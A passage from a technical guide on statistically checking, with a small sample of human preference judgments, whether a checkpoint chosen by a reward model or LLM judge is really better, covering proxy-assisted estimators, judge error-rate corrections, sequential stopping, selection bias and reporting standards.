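The proxy doesn't have to score a huge number of prompts. If people label n of N prompts, the reduction in variance is 1 − n/N of the maximum, so ten times as many prompts as labels already gives 90% of it. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) found that precision levelled off at about 100 judged items per label.

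Even so, the proxy may cost more than the labels it saves. With 68% agreement, 100 human labels and 1,000 prompts, it adds the equivalent of about 13 labels. Those would cost about $10 at 80 cents each, while 1,000 simulated judgments cost $12 at AlpacaFarm's price. Combining human and proxy judgments makes more sense when human labels are expensive, or when the team already has the proxy's judgments on fresh prompts.

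### Savings on real preferences

Xu and Sun tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena. They removed ties, which left 39,716 comparisons, and had GPT-5.2 pick the better response in each. Its picks matched the human votes 68.34% of the time. They then estimated the win rate of one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, using 100 to 500 human labels and 1,000 or 2,000 extra GPT-5.2 labels, repeating each setting 1,000 times.

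GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 72.05% of the comparisons involving GPT-4-1106-Preview, but PPI++ gave only a marginal improvement because people preferred that model 76% of the time. The correlation between GPT-5.2's judgments and people's was only 0.18, which made 100 human labels worth about 103. In a balanced comparison, the same agreement rate would have made them worth about 124. By the variance formula, fixing λ at 1 would have raised the standard error for 100 labels from about 4.3 points to at least 5.3.

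A rule that always picked GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed with people 76% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 did, without distinguishing the prompts that model won from those it lost. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.2 chose GPT-4-1106-Preview in about 81% of comparisons and recognized only about a third of its losses. A high agreement rate can come mostly from one model being much better, so a team should calculate the correlation for the comparison it is making.

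Xu and Sun got better results by using the proxy only where it seemed reliable. They trained a classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and applied the adjustment only to comparisons that passed this filter. Filtering the judged and unjudged comparisons the same way keeps the estimate unbiased. Filtering can help when, for example, a proxy correlates positively with human preference on writing prompts but negatively on coding prompts, so that the overall correlation is close to zero. The classifier needs human judgments to train on, so this approach suits teams that have plenty from earlier evaluations.

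Zhou and colleagues measured the reduction in labels needed for the same precision on 121 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena and 14 from MT-Bench, each with more than 100 human judgments. The table gives the average reduction.

| Proxy | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
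| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

All the proxies except GPT-4 are reward models. A small one did nearly as well as GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, and fine-tuning on human judgments helped more than switching proxies. For each language model under evaluation, the researchers fine-tuned the reward model only on comparisons among the others, so the gains carried over to a model absent from the fine-tuning data. A team could fine-tune on judgments from its earlier spot checks in the same way.

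A 12.2% saving reduces 263 judgments to about 231, and a 24.8% saving to about 198. These averages are probably slightly too high, because the squared correlation measured on 100 judgments would average about 1% even for a useless proxy.

Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the saving from a small pilot, but this gives only a rough estimate. If the correlation in a pilot of 50 labels is 0.36, its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.58, which corresponds to a saving of 1% to 34%. A pilot can rule out a large saving from a poor proxy, but the team shouldn't cut its planned number of labels based on the pilot.

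Other tasks can offer larger gains. In Divekar's test on product search, people and a language model judged whether the top four results were relevant. With 30 human labels, adding the model's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels alone would have given. The researcher paid $946 for the model to judge 60,000 searches, but 3,000 searches, at about $47, gave nearly the same precision.

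Divekar also used 100 labels to rank three versions of a live search system, and an A/B test later confirmed the order. The uncorrected judgments did not separate the versions because they overrated all three. The result is encouraging, but three versions are too few to show that the method ranks reliably.

### Why each model needs its own labels

A different correction uses the proxy's error rates. Let w be the share of human wins that the proxy also counts as wins, and l the share of human losses that it also counts as losses. Then

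true win rate = (proxy's win rate + l − 1) / (w + l − 1)

Suppose the proxy gives a model a 54% win rate, and w and l are both 68%. The corrected win rate is 0.22/0.36, or 61%. Symmetric errors had pulled the win rate towards 50%, so the correction moves it back away.

With this formula, a team could measure the error rates once and reuse them for every later model, with no new labels. But small changes in the error rates have large effects on the estimated win rate. If w were 72% and l were 64% for the new model, the same 54% would imply a true win rate of 50%.

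*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods that account for uncertainty in the error rates. The first draws thousands of plausible values for w, l and the proxy's win rate, puts each set into the formula, and uses the average or most likely result. The second, a Bayesian version of the Dawid–Skene model, infers how accurate each of several judges is by comparing their verdicts, even without human labels.

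They tested the methods on six datasets with judges that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without human labels for the systems being compared, the results were mixed. On summaries, the Dawid–Skene method used labels from other systems and reduced the average error in the win rate from 16.7 to 11.0 points. With no labels at all, it raised the error on MT-Bench from 16.2 to 18.8 points. Labels for the same comparison worked more reliably, and labeling 30% of the data was generally enough to improve on the uncorrected judge. That percentage is hard to apply elsewhere because the precision of the error rates depends on the number of labels, not their share of the data.

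Reusing error rates can make estimates worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two larger models judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, estimated in three ways.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge | Error rates shared between the models | PPI++ with labels for each model |
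|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, both judges ranked the worse model higher, and sharing error rates made the mistake much larger, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were far less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen 2.5's. The quantity w + l − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. In mathematics, the differences in judge quality could have been due to chance, but sharing error rates still produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

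PPI++ with separate labels for each model did best, but it still greatly overestimated Gemma 3's lead in biology, and most of its biology intervals did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends distrusting every estimate when the judge is this poor. An unrepresentative set of labelled questions may also have contributed to the errors, because PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight and relies mainly on the labels.

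These were questions with correct answers, but the danger is at least as great when choosing a checkpoint, because overoptimization can make the proxy overrate a late checkpoint more than an earlier one. Error rates from the earlier checkpoint would hide this extra overrating, which the spot check is meant to find.

### What limits the saving

Better statistical methods can't get much more information from the same proxy. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used control variates to evaluate summaries and answers to questions, and reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no unbiased estimator could do better with the same metric and human judgments. The two obstacles they identified are the metric's weak correlation with human judgment and the noise in the human judgments.

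Disagreement between raters limits even an ideal proxy. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of balanced comparisons, which gives their judgments a correlation of 0.4. Even a proxy that gave the exact share of raters who prefer each response couldn't predict which rater would provide a given label. Its squared correlation with a single judgment would be at most 0.4, so 100 labels used with the proxy could be worth no more than about 167 without it. For a proxy to agree with individual raters 90% of the time, the raters would have to agree with each other at least 82% of the time. Clearer instructions can therefore improve the labels and increase the number of labels a proxy saves.

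Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of its answers. That accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful judge, because a judge that called every answer correct would match it. In 1,000 answers, the most informative judge with this accuracy would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is 0.44, so 100 labels used with the judge are as informative as 180 labels without it. In general, if the model and the judge are both right a share p of the time, the squared correlation is at most 1 − 1/(2p), which is always below one half.

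The same arithmetic applies to preferences, with the win rate in place of accuracy. GPT-5.2 agreed with people less often than GPT-4-1106-Preview won, so this limit applied, and the actual saving was far below it. When two checkpoints are closely matched, any useful proxy agrees with people more often than either checkpoint wins, and disagreement among raters becomes the more important limit.

### Directing labels to the closest comparisons

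A team with five checkpoints has ten pairs to compare, and may want to collect more labels on the closest pairs as results come in. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. The team records its probability of choosing each pair and uses it to weight the judgments, as with a targeted sample of prompts. Without these weights, the pairs it sampled most would have too much influence, and the ranking could stay wrong however much data it collected. The method also sets a separate λ for each pair, so a proxy that is unreliable about one pair needn't make the estimates for the others worse.

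Every pair must keep some chance of being selected. The researchers prove that if a pair's chance shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual speed, even with a language model as judge, because human preferences are noisy. In their synthetic experiments, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% for the same precision, but the saving depends on the judge's quality and how much the comparisons differ in cost.

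### When a team can stop early

The more often a team tests, the more likely it is to stop on a false positive. If two models are equally liked and each test is at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is 14% with five evenly spaced tests, about 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. A team that tested after every judgment and kept collecting judgments indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference between identical models.

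Stopping collecting labels is harmless if the reason is unrelated to the result, such as running out of money. A stricter significance threshold is enough for a few planned tests, but a team that wants to check after every judgment needs a sequential test, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose the team wants to detect a win rate of 60%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each win, and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each loss. If there is no preference, wins and losses are equally likely, so the score stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the score after every judgment, stop when it reaches 20, and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

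The check can also stop without a positive result when the score falls to 0.1. Stopping this way can't create a false positive, and if the true win rate is 60%, it happens at most 10% of the time. With both stopping rules, the check takes roughly 130 judgments on average if people prefer the model 60% of the time, and a little over 100 if they have no preference. A one-sided fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 214.

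Because of this flexibility, the sequential test requires more wins at any particular point. After 100 judgments, it needs 63 wins, whereas a single test planned for that point would need 59. It is also poor at detecting preferences smaller than the one it was designed for. If the true win rate is 55%, it will stop without detecting the preference more often than it detects it. Like the fixed test, it assumes that the judgments are independent, so the prompts should come in random order.

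A check that stops early because of a good result tends to exaggerate the win rate. This test can stop in the model's favour after 17 straight wins at the earliest, when the measured win rate is 100%. The team can then claim that people prefer the model, but to estimate by how much, the team needs a method designed for early stopping.

A team that combines human and proxy judgments still needs a stopping rule. The guarantees of Sargent and colleagues hold at an evaluation time fixed in advance, so a team can't recalculate the combined estimate after every batch and stop when its interval first excludes 50%. They cite work on rankings that remain valid whenever the evaluation stops, but that method uses only human comparisons. A simple alternative is to fix three sample sizes beforehand and test the combined estimate at each, using a significance threshold of 5%/3, or about 1.7%. This keeps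 the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%, provided the first test has enough labels for the estimate's standard error to be reliable.

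## Reading the result, acting on it and reporting it

A spot check produces counts of wins, losses and ties. The team turns them into a win rate with an interval around it, then compares the interval with 50% and with any margin it fixed beforehand. If the whole interval is above 50%, people agree with the proxy that the chosen model is better, and if it is all below 50%, they disagree. An interval that includes 50% gives no clear answer, which is usual when the models are close. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 generated texts per human evaluation. With 100 judgments, a model that people prefer 55% of the time gets a significant win only 13% of the time.

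### When people agree with the proxy

Clear agreement between people and the proxy is a good reason to keep the chosen model over the one it was compared with. The team should still check whether they also agree on the size of the lead. A proxy whose errors affect both models equally tends to understate the lead, so if the proxy overstates it, some of its errors probably favour the chosen model.

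In the invented training run with five checkpoints, the proxy gave step 400 a win rate of 77% against the starting model, while the true rate was 57%. If people preferred step 400 in 171 of 300 judgments, the interval would run from 51% to 62%. They would agree with the proxy that step 400 is better than the starting model, but the proxy's win rate would be 20 points too high. At step 200 it was only 3 points too high. A gap that grows during training is a sign of overoptimization, so this team should ask raters to compare step 400 with an earlier checkpoint, even though the check succeeded.

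### When there is no clear answer

If the chosen model wins 28 of 50 judgments, its win rate is 56%, the interval runs from 42% to 69%, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.48. This result is compatible with a strong preference for the chosen model, no preference, or a moderate preference for the other model, so it would be wrong to report that people found the models equally good.

Machine translation has a well-known example of this mistake. Wei and colleagues describe a 2018 evaluation that found no significant difference between human and machine translations of Chinese news, which its authors declared a tie. Another team then evaluated the translations in other ways and found significant differences. The first evaluation had followed the standards of its field and used a reasonable number of judgments, so a tie can also result from asking raters a question that doesn't reveal the difference.

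Lee recommends reporting both the win rate and the smallest margin the check could reliably detect. With 50 judgments and 80% power, that margin is about 20 points above 50%, or a true win rate of about 70%. Readers can then see that the check had little chance of detecting the smaller differences that usually separate two checkpoints.

An unclear result is still worth something. Suppose the chosen model's true win rate is either 60% or 45%, and before the check the team is 80% sure that it is 60%, perhaps because people have liked most of the proxy's earlier choices. The odds are then 4 to 1. Each judgment changes the odds according to how much more likely it is under one rate than under the other:

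new odds = old odds × (0.60/0.45)^wins × (0.40/0.55)^losses

For 28 wins and 22 losses, the two factors multiply to about 2.9, which raises the odds to 11.4 to 1, or a probability of 92%. The table gives the results for other counts and for a team that starts out undecided.

| Wins in 50 | p-value | Belief in 60%, starting from 80% | Belief in 60%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 8% | 2% |
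| 22 | 48% | 23% | 7% |
| 25 | 100% | 65% | 32% |
| 28 | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| 30 | 20% | 97% | 91% |

None of these results is significant. Although 22 and 28 wins have the same p-value, the first team would be 23% sure that it chose well after 22 wins and 92% sure after 28. An even split would lower its confidence from 80% to 65%, because 25 wins are more likely if the true rate is 45% than if it is 60%.

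The example makes a small check look more powerful than it usually is, because it allows only two possible win rates that are 15 points apart. Suppose the team instead expects a true win rate of about 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which makes it 84% sure that people prefer the chosen model. It would be 90% sure after 28 wins and 63% sure after 22. The bad result still changes the team's confidence more than the good one, which is roughly what the team expected.

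Lee argues that a human evaluation without some justification of its power shouldn't count as reliable evidence for or against an improvement. That is a good rule for claims in a paper, but it is too strict for a team that has to choose a checkpoint today, even if the evidence is weak. After 22 wins in 50, the team in the first example should no longer rely on the proxy to justify releasing the chosen model if an earlier checkpoint is available, though it can't claim that people dislike the model.

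The team may prefer to collect more judgments, which is safe if it planned for this. Wei and colleagues simulate a plan with three equal batches, testing after each at a significance threshold of 2.21%. They also stop if the p-value is above 50%, since the remaining judgments are then unlikely to produce a significant result, so a team would stop with 27 wins in its first 50 judgments but continue with 28. A team with no such plan can treat the first sample as a pilot and analyse a new sample separately.

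### When the proxy is closer to the truth

A serious argument against deferring to a small human sample at all is that it can be less accurate than a biased proxy. An estimate from 50 human judgments has a standard error of about 7 points. A proxy that overrates the chosen model by 3 points but scores 2,000 prompts has a typical error of about 3.2 points. If the two disagree in this example, the proxy is more likely to be near the truth.

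The table shows how many human judgments it takes to match the typical error of a proxy with 2,000 comparisons.

| Proxy's bias | Human judgments with the same typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 1,110 |
| 3 points | about 245 |
| 5 points | about 95 |
| 7 points | about 50 |
| 10 points | about 25 |

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, found this advantage in real data. They studied 1,324 pairs of translation systems from 2016 to 2019 and asked how often an automatic metric gave the higher score to the system that people rated lower. BERTScore, which measures how similar a translation is to a human one, was wrong on about 9% of pairs after they removed the effects of noisy human labels and limited test sets. A human evaluation needed about 600 judgments per system to match that error rate. In one case they cite from a 2020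 translation competition, human raters disagreed with most of the metrics about two systems, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics.

This is good evidence that a small human evaluation can be a worse guide than an automatic metric. But Wei and Jia could tell that BERTScore had little bias only because each system already had at least 1,300 human judgments. On summaries, even the best metric was wrong on about 29% of the 136 pairs formed from 17 systems. Nobody could have known from the metrics alone that they worked well on translations and poorly on summaries.

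The translation systems were also an easier case than a checkpoint chosen by reward. BERTScore was new at the time, so developers almost certainly hadn't trained those systems to score well on it. With a reward model, both training and selection tend to increase the bias, which can be well above 3 points. In AlpacaFarm, the simulated annotators gave ChatGPT a win rate 8.5 points higher than people did. By the arithmetic in the table, about 35 human judgments would have had a typical error smaller than that. Wei and Jia also acknowledge that their analysis assumes human judgments are unbiased, although professional linguists and crowdworkers can rank systems differently.

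The proxy's steadiness can also be misleading. Wei and Jia report that BERTScore reached significance on more than half of the pairs for which human evaluation did not. Such results may only reflect bias in the proxy. If people like two models equally but the proxy scores one higher 53% of the time, a test on 2,000 comparisons will show a significant preference about 77% of the time.

Validating the judge against people doesn't remove this problem. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when people and the judge were in "almost perfect" agreement. One of the paper's demonstrations uses a real language-model judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters. The researchers in the scenario combine several judges, keep separate validation data and have two people score a random subset, but still get a highly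 significant but false result. Arawjo advises never running tests directly on a judge's scores, and instead correcting the scores with human labels.

The weight given to each source should depend on how large the team thinks the proxy's bias could be. Suppose the proxy gives a win rate of 58% and 50 human judgments give 50%. If the proxy is typically off by 3 points in either direction, weighting each source by its precision gives a combined estimate of about 57%. If it is typically off by 10 points, the combined estimate is about 53%.

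The team can only learn which is realistic by recording both the proxy's win rate and the human win rate from every check. Ten past checks with 50 judgments each would measure the proxy's average bias with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. But those checks would only cover earlier runs, and the bias could be larger in a longer run or one with a weaker KL penalty.

### Acting on a clear disagreement

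Suppose the reward model scores the chosen model higher on 134 of 200 prompts (67%), but people prefer it on only 80 (40%, interval 33% to 47%). Noise in the human sample can't explain a gap this large. Before attributing the gap to the reward model, the team should rule out simple mistakes, such as swapped labels, the wrong checkpoint, or different sampling settings in the two evaluations.

It can then look for the prompts on which human judgments and the proxy differ, starting by comparing them across response lengths and task types, because this requires no new judgments. In this invented example, they differ mostly on long responses.

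| Chosen model's response | Prompts | Proxy prefers it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer than the other | 120 | 90 (75%) | 38 (32%) |
| Similar in length or shorter | 80 | 44 (55%) | 42 (52%) |

The pattern suggests that the reward model overvalues length, but the team found it by searching. Trying ten unrelated ways of splitting the prompts gives about a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference by luck. Reading some of the long responses will show whether they contain padding, and a small set of new labels on new prompts can test the explanation.

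The quickest remedy is usually to go back to an earlier checkpoint. After its GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so a team that fixes several things after a disagreement should run its next check on the combined model.

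A longer-term remedy is to collect new preferences on the kind of response the proxy misjudged and retrain the reward model. In the example, the new data would be pairs in which one response is much longer than the other.

A team can reasonably collect a second sample after a disappointing result, and in the translation competition the second sample did favour the metrics. But if the team repeats only the checks that go against its model and reports only the repeats, its model gets a second chance to pass that its rivals don't get. The team should report both samples, or decide before collecting the first under what conditions it will collect a second.

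### Why a second choice needs a second sample

After a disagreement, the team may ask people about several other checkpoints and keep the one they like best. This is a sensible way to choose, but it makes the human judgments a selection set, so the winner's curse applies to them as it does to proxy scores. Suppose people compare each of five equally good checkpoints with the starting model, with 80 judgments for each. The best of the five will look about 6.5 points better than it is, which could easily make a checkpoint that is no better than the starting model look like an improvement.

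The same effect appears on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based entirely on human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4.

To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models landed between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places. The paper is less clear about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. Its summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20.

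Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why the usual correction for multiple tests may not be enough. It works if the team lists all its candidates before seeing any results. If the first result influences which checkpoint the team tries next, later candidates depend on the sample, so testing them on that sample is no longer an independent evaluation. Collecting new judgments on the old prompts only partly solves this, because the team may already have adapted the model to those prompts.

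The simplest solution is a new sample for every round, but the cost adds up. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a cautious formula for the total. For T rounds, with every estimate to be within h of the truth and a total risk of failure q, the number of judgments is

T × ln(2T/q) / (2h²)

For accuracy to within 10 points with a 5% risk of error, one round takes about 185 judgments. Five rounds take about 265 each, or 1,325 in all.

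Dwork and colleagues propose a cheaper approach that limits how much the team learns from the sample. Their method compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data, and usually reports only that the two agree. When they disagree, it adds random noise to the figure it reports. With a few hundred human judgments, the noise would probably hide any difference between checkpoints.

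A simpler version is practical, however. Someone outside the team can keep the prompts and judgments secret and report only "pass" or "fail". If the team stops at the first pass, it makes each new attempt knowing only that the earlier ones failed. A significance threshold of about 1.7% per attempt is then strict enough for three planned attempts.

Reusing a test set doesn't always do much damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers made after many teams had developed models on the old ones. Scores were generally lower on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and the researchers found little or no overfitting. Those benchmarks have thousands of images, so chance affects each score only slightly. With a human sample of 100 judgments,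 chance can determine the whole order of five similar checkpoints.

### One check from plan to report

Suppose a team has 12 checkpoints from one run and can collect 400 decisive judgments. Its reward model ranks checkpoint 10 first. The team also favors checkpoint 10 because it did better than earlier checkpoints on automatic programming tests. Checkpoint 5 has a much lower KL divergence and looks like the most plausible rival. The team writes down two claims before collecting any judgments.

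1. People prefer checkpoint 10 to the starting model. This comparison gets 120 judgments, enough for about 90% power if the true win rate is 65%.
2. Checkpoint 10 is not worse than checkpoint 5 by 10 points or more, meaning that its true win rate against checkpoint 5 is above 40%. This comparison gets 280 judgments, which give about 95% power if people like the two equally and 85% if the true rate is 48%.

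The team will test the second claim only if the first succeeds, which keeps the chance of making any false claim at or below 5%. It will use new prompts, one rater per prompt and random order. It will collect comparisons until it has the planned number of decisive judgments, regardless of which model is ahead.

The second claim makes sense only because checkpoint 10 has another advantage. Without one, the team would have no reason to accept even a small loss in human preference.

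A 10-point margin is generous, and the team should admit that its budget influenced the choice, because a 5-point margin would take about 856 judgments. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), a study of programs that sort documents by theme, made the budget's role explicit by using simulations to find the smallest margin its human ratings could establish with 90% power. That rule is consistent, but it gives smaller studies more lenient margins. It would give this team a margin of about 9 points. The team also has to decide, before it sees the data, whether users would mind a loss that large.

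The check takes 500 comparisons, because 100 of them end in ties. At 80 cents each, it costs about $400.

| Comparison | Wins for checkpoint 10 | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76 | 44 | 21 | 63% | 95% interval 54% to 71% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 135 | 145 | 79 | 48% | One-sided 95% lower bound 43% |

The first interval is entirely above 50%, so the team can say that people prefer checkpoint 10 to the starting model. The lower bound in the second comparison is above 40%, so the team can also say that checkpoint 10 is not worse than checkpoint 5 by 10 points or more.

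The check doesn't show that checkpoint 10 is better than checkpoint 5, or that the two are equal, because the two-sided interval for that comparison runs from about 42% to 54%. The lower bound of 43% is too low for a reader who would tolerate a loss of only 5 points. The check also doesn't show that checkpoint 10 is the best of the 12, because people never saw outputs from the other ten.

The check also gives some reason to doubt the reward model. Suppose the reward model preferred checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 5 on 171 of the same 280 prompts, or 61%. That is 13 points above the human figure, a gap of about three standard errors. The reward model seems to overrate the later checkpoint, even though the model selected with it passed both tests.

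The team can keep checkpoint 10 for its programming ability, as planned. Without that advantage, checkpoint 5 would be the slightly better bet. But if the team switched because checkpoint 5 won 145 to 135, it couldn't quote the 52% win rate as an independent estimate. Even if people liked two checkpoints equally, the winner of a 280-judgment comparison would get about 52.4% of the judgments on average.

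A paper could publish this sentence:

> Raters preferred checkpoint 10 to the starting model in 76 of 120 decisive comparisons (63%, 95% interval 54% to 71%). They preferred it to checkpoint 5 in 135 of 280 decisive comparisons (48%), and the one-sided 95% lower bound of 43% is above the 40% limit we set in advance. Raters did not judge the other ten checkpoints.

This one claims too much:

> A human evaluation with 400 judgments confirmed that our reward model selects the best checkpoint, which outperforms the starting model and matches earlier checkpoints.

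Only the claim about the starting model is justified. "Best" covers ten checkpoints that nobody judged, and "matches earlier checkpoints" implies equality with all of them, when the evaluation showed only a limited loss against one. The figure 400 makes each comparison look larger than it was. "Our reward model selects" presents one choice in one run as a general ability. Zhang and colleagues argue for evaluating the selection procedure as a whole, but that would take several training runs, with a human check of the model chosen in each.

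In a larger check, a model can be significantly worse than another and still pass a non-inferiority test. If it wins 460 of 1,000 judgments, people clearly prefer the other model, but the lower bound on its win rate is about 43%, which is within a 10-point margin of 50%. A paper that reported only "not inferior" would mislead its readers.

### What to report and what to ask

Many papers leave out even basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed used any statistical test. Its checklist includes reporting the sample size and why it gives enough statistical power, the uncertainty of every main score, and the demographics of human raters.

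Two older resources cover human evaluation in more detail. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording how a single human evaluation was run. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of the form before the study, and selects 20 of its questions, including those about how the outputs were chosen, what training the raters had and what they saw on screen.

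Neither was designed for a model that a proxy had already chosen. A report on such a check should give:

- the number of candidates, the proxy that chose among them, and the prompts it used
- the comparison model, and why the team picked it
- the claims, margins and stopping rule, with the date on which the team fixed them
- where the human prompts came from, and whether the team had used them before
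- who the raters were, how many there were, and how many judged each prompt
- wins, losses and ties for each comparison, with an interval and the smallest margin the check could reliably detect
- the proxy's win rate on the same prompts
- every other human check of these candidates, including any that went badly

The individual judgments are worth publishing too, along with the responses if the prompts aren't private. Other people can then apply their own rule for ties or check whether the length of the responses affected the judgments.

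A reviewer won't always get all of this, and can learn a lot from a few questions:

- Did people see any candidate that the proxy rejected, and who chose it?
- Did the authors set the sample size and margins before they saw results?
- Would the authors have reported the check if it had gone the other way?
- If they claim that two models are equal, how large a difference could the check have missed?
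- Did they change the model after the check, and if so, did people judge the new version?
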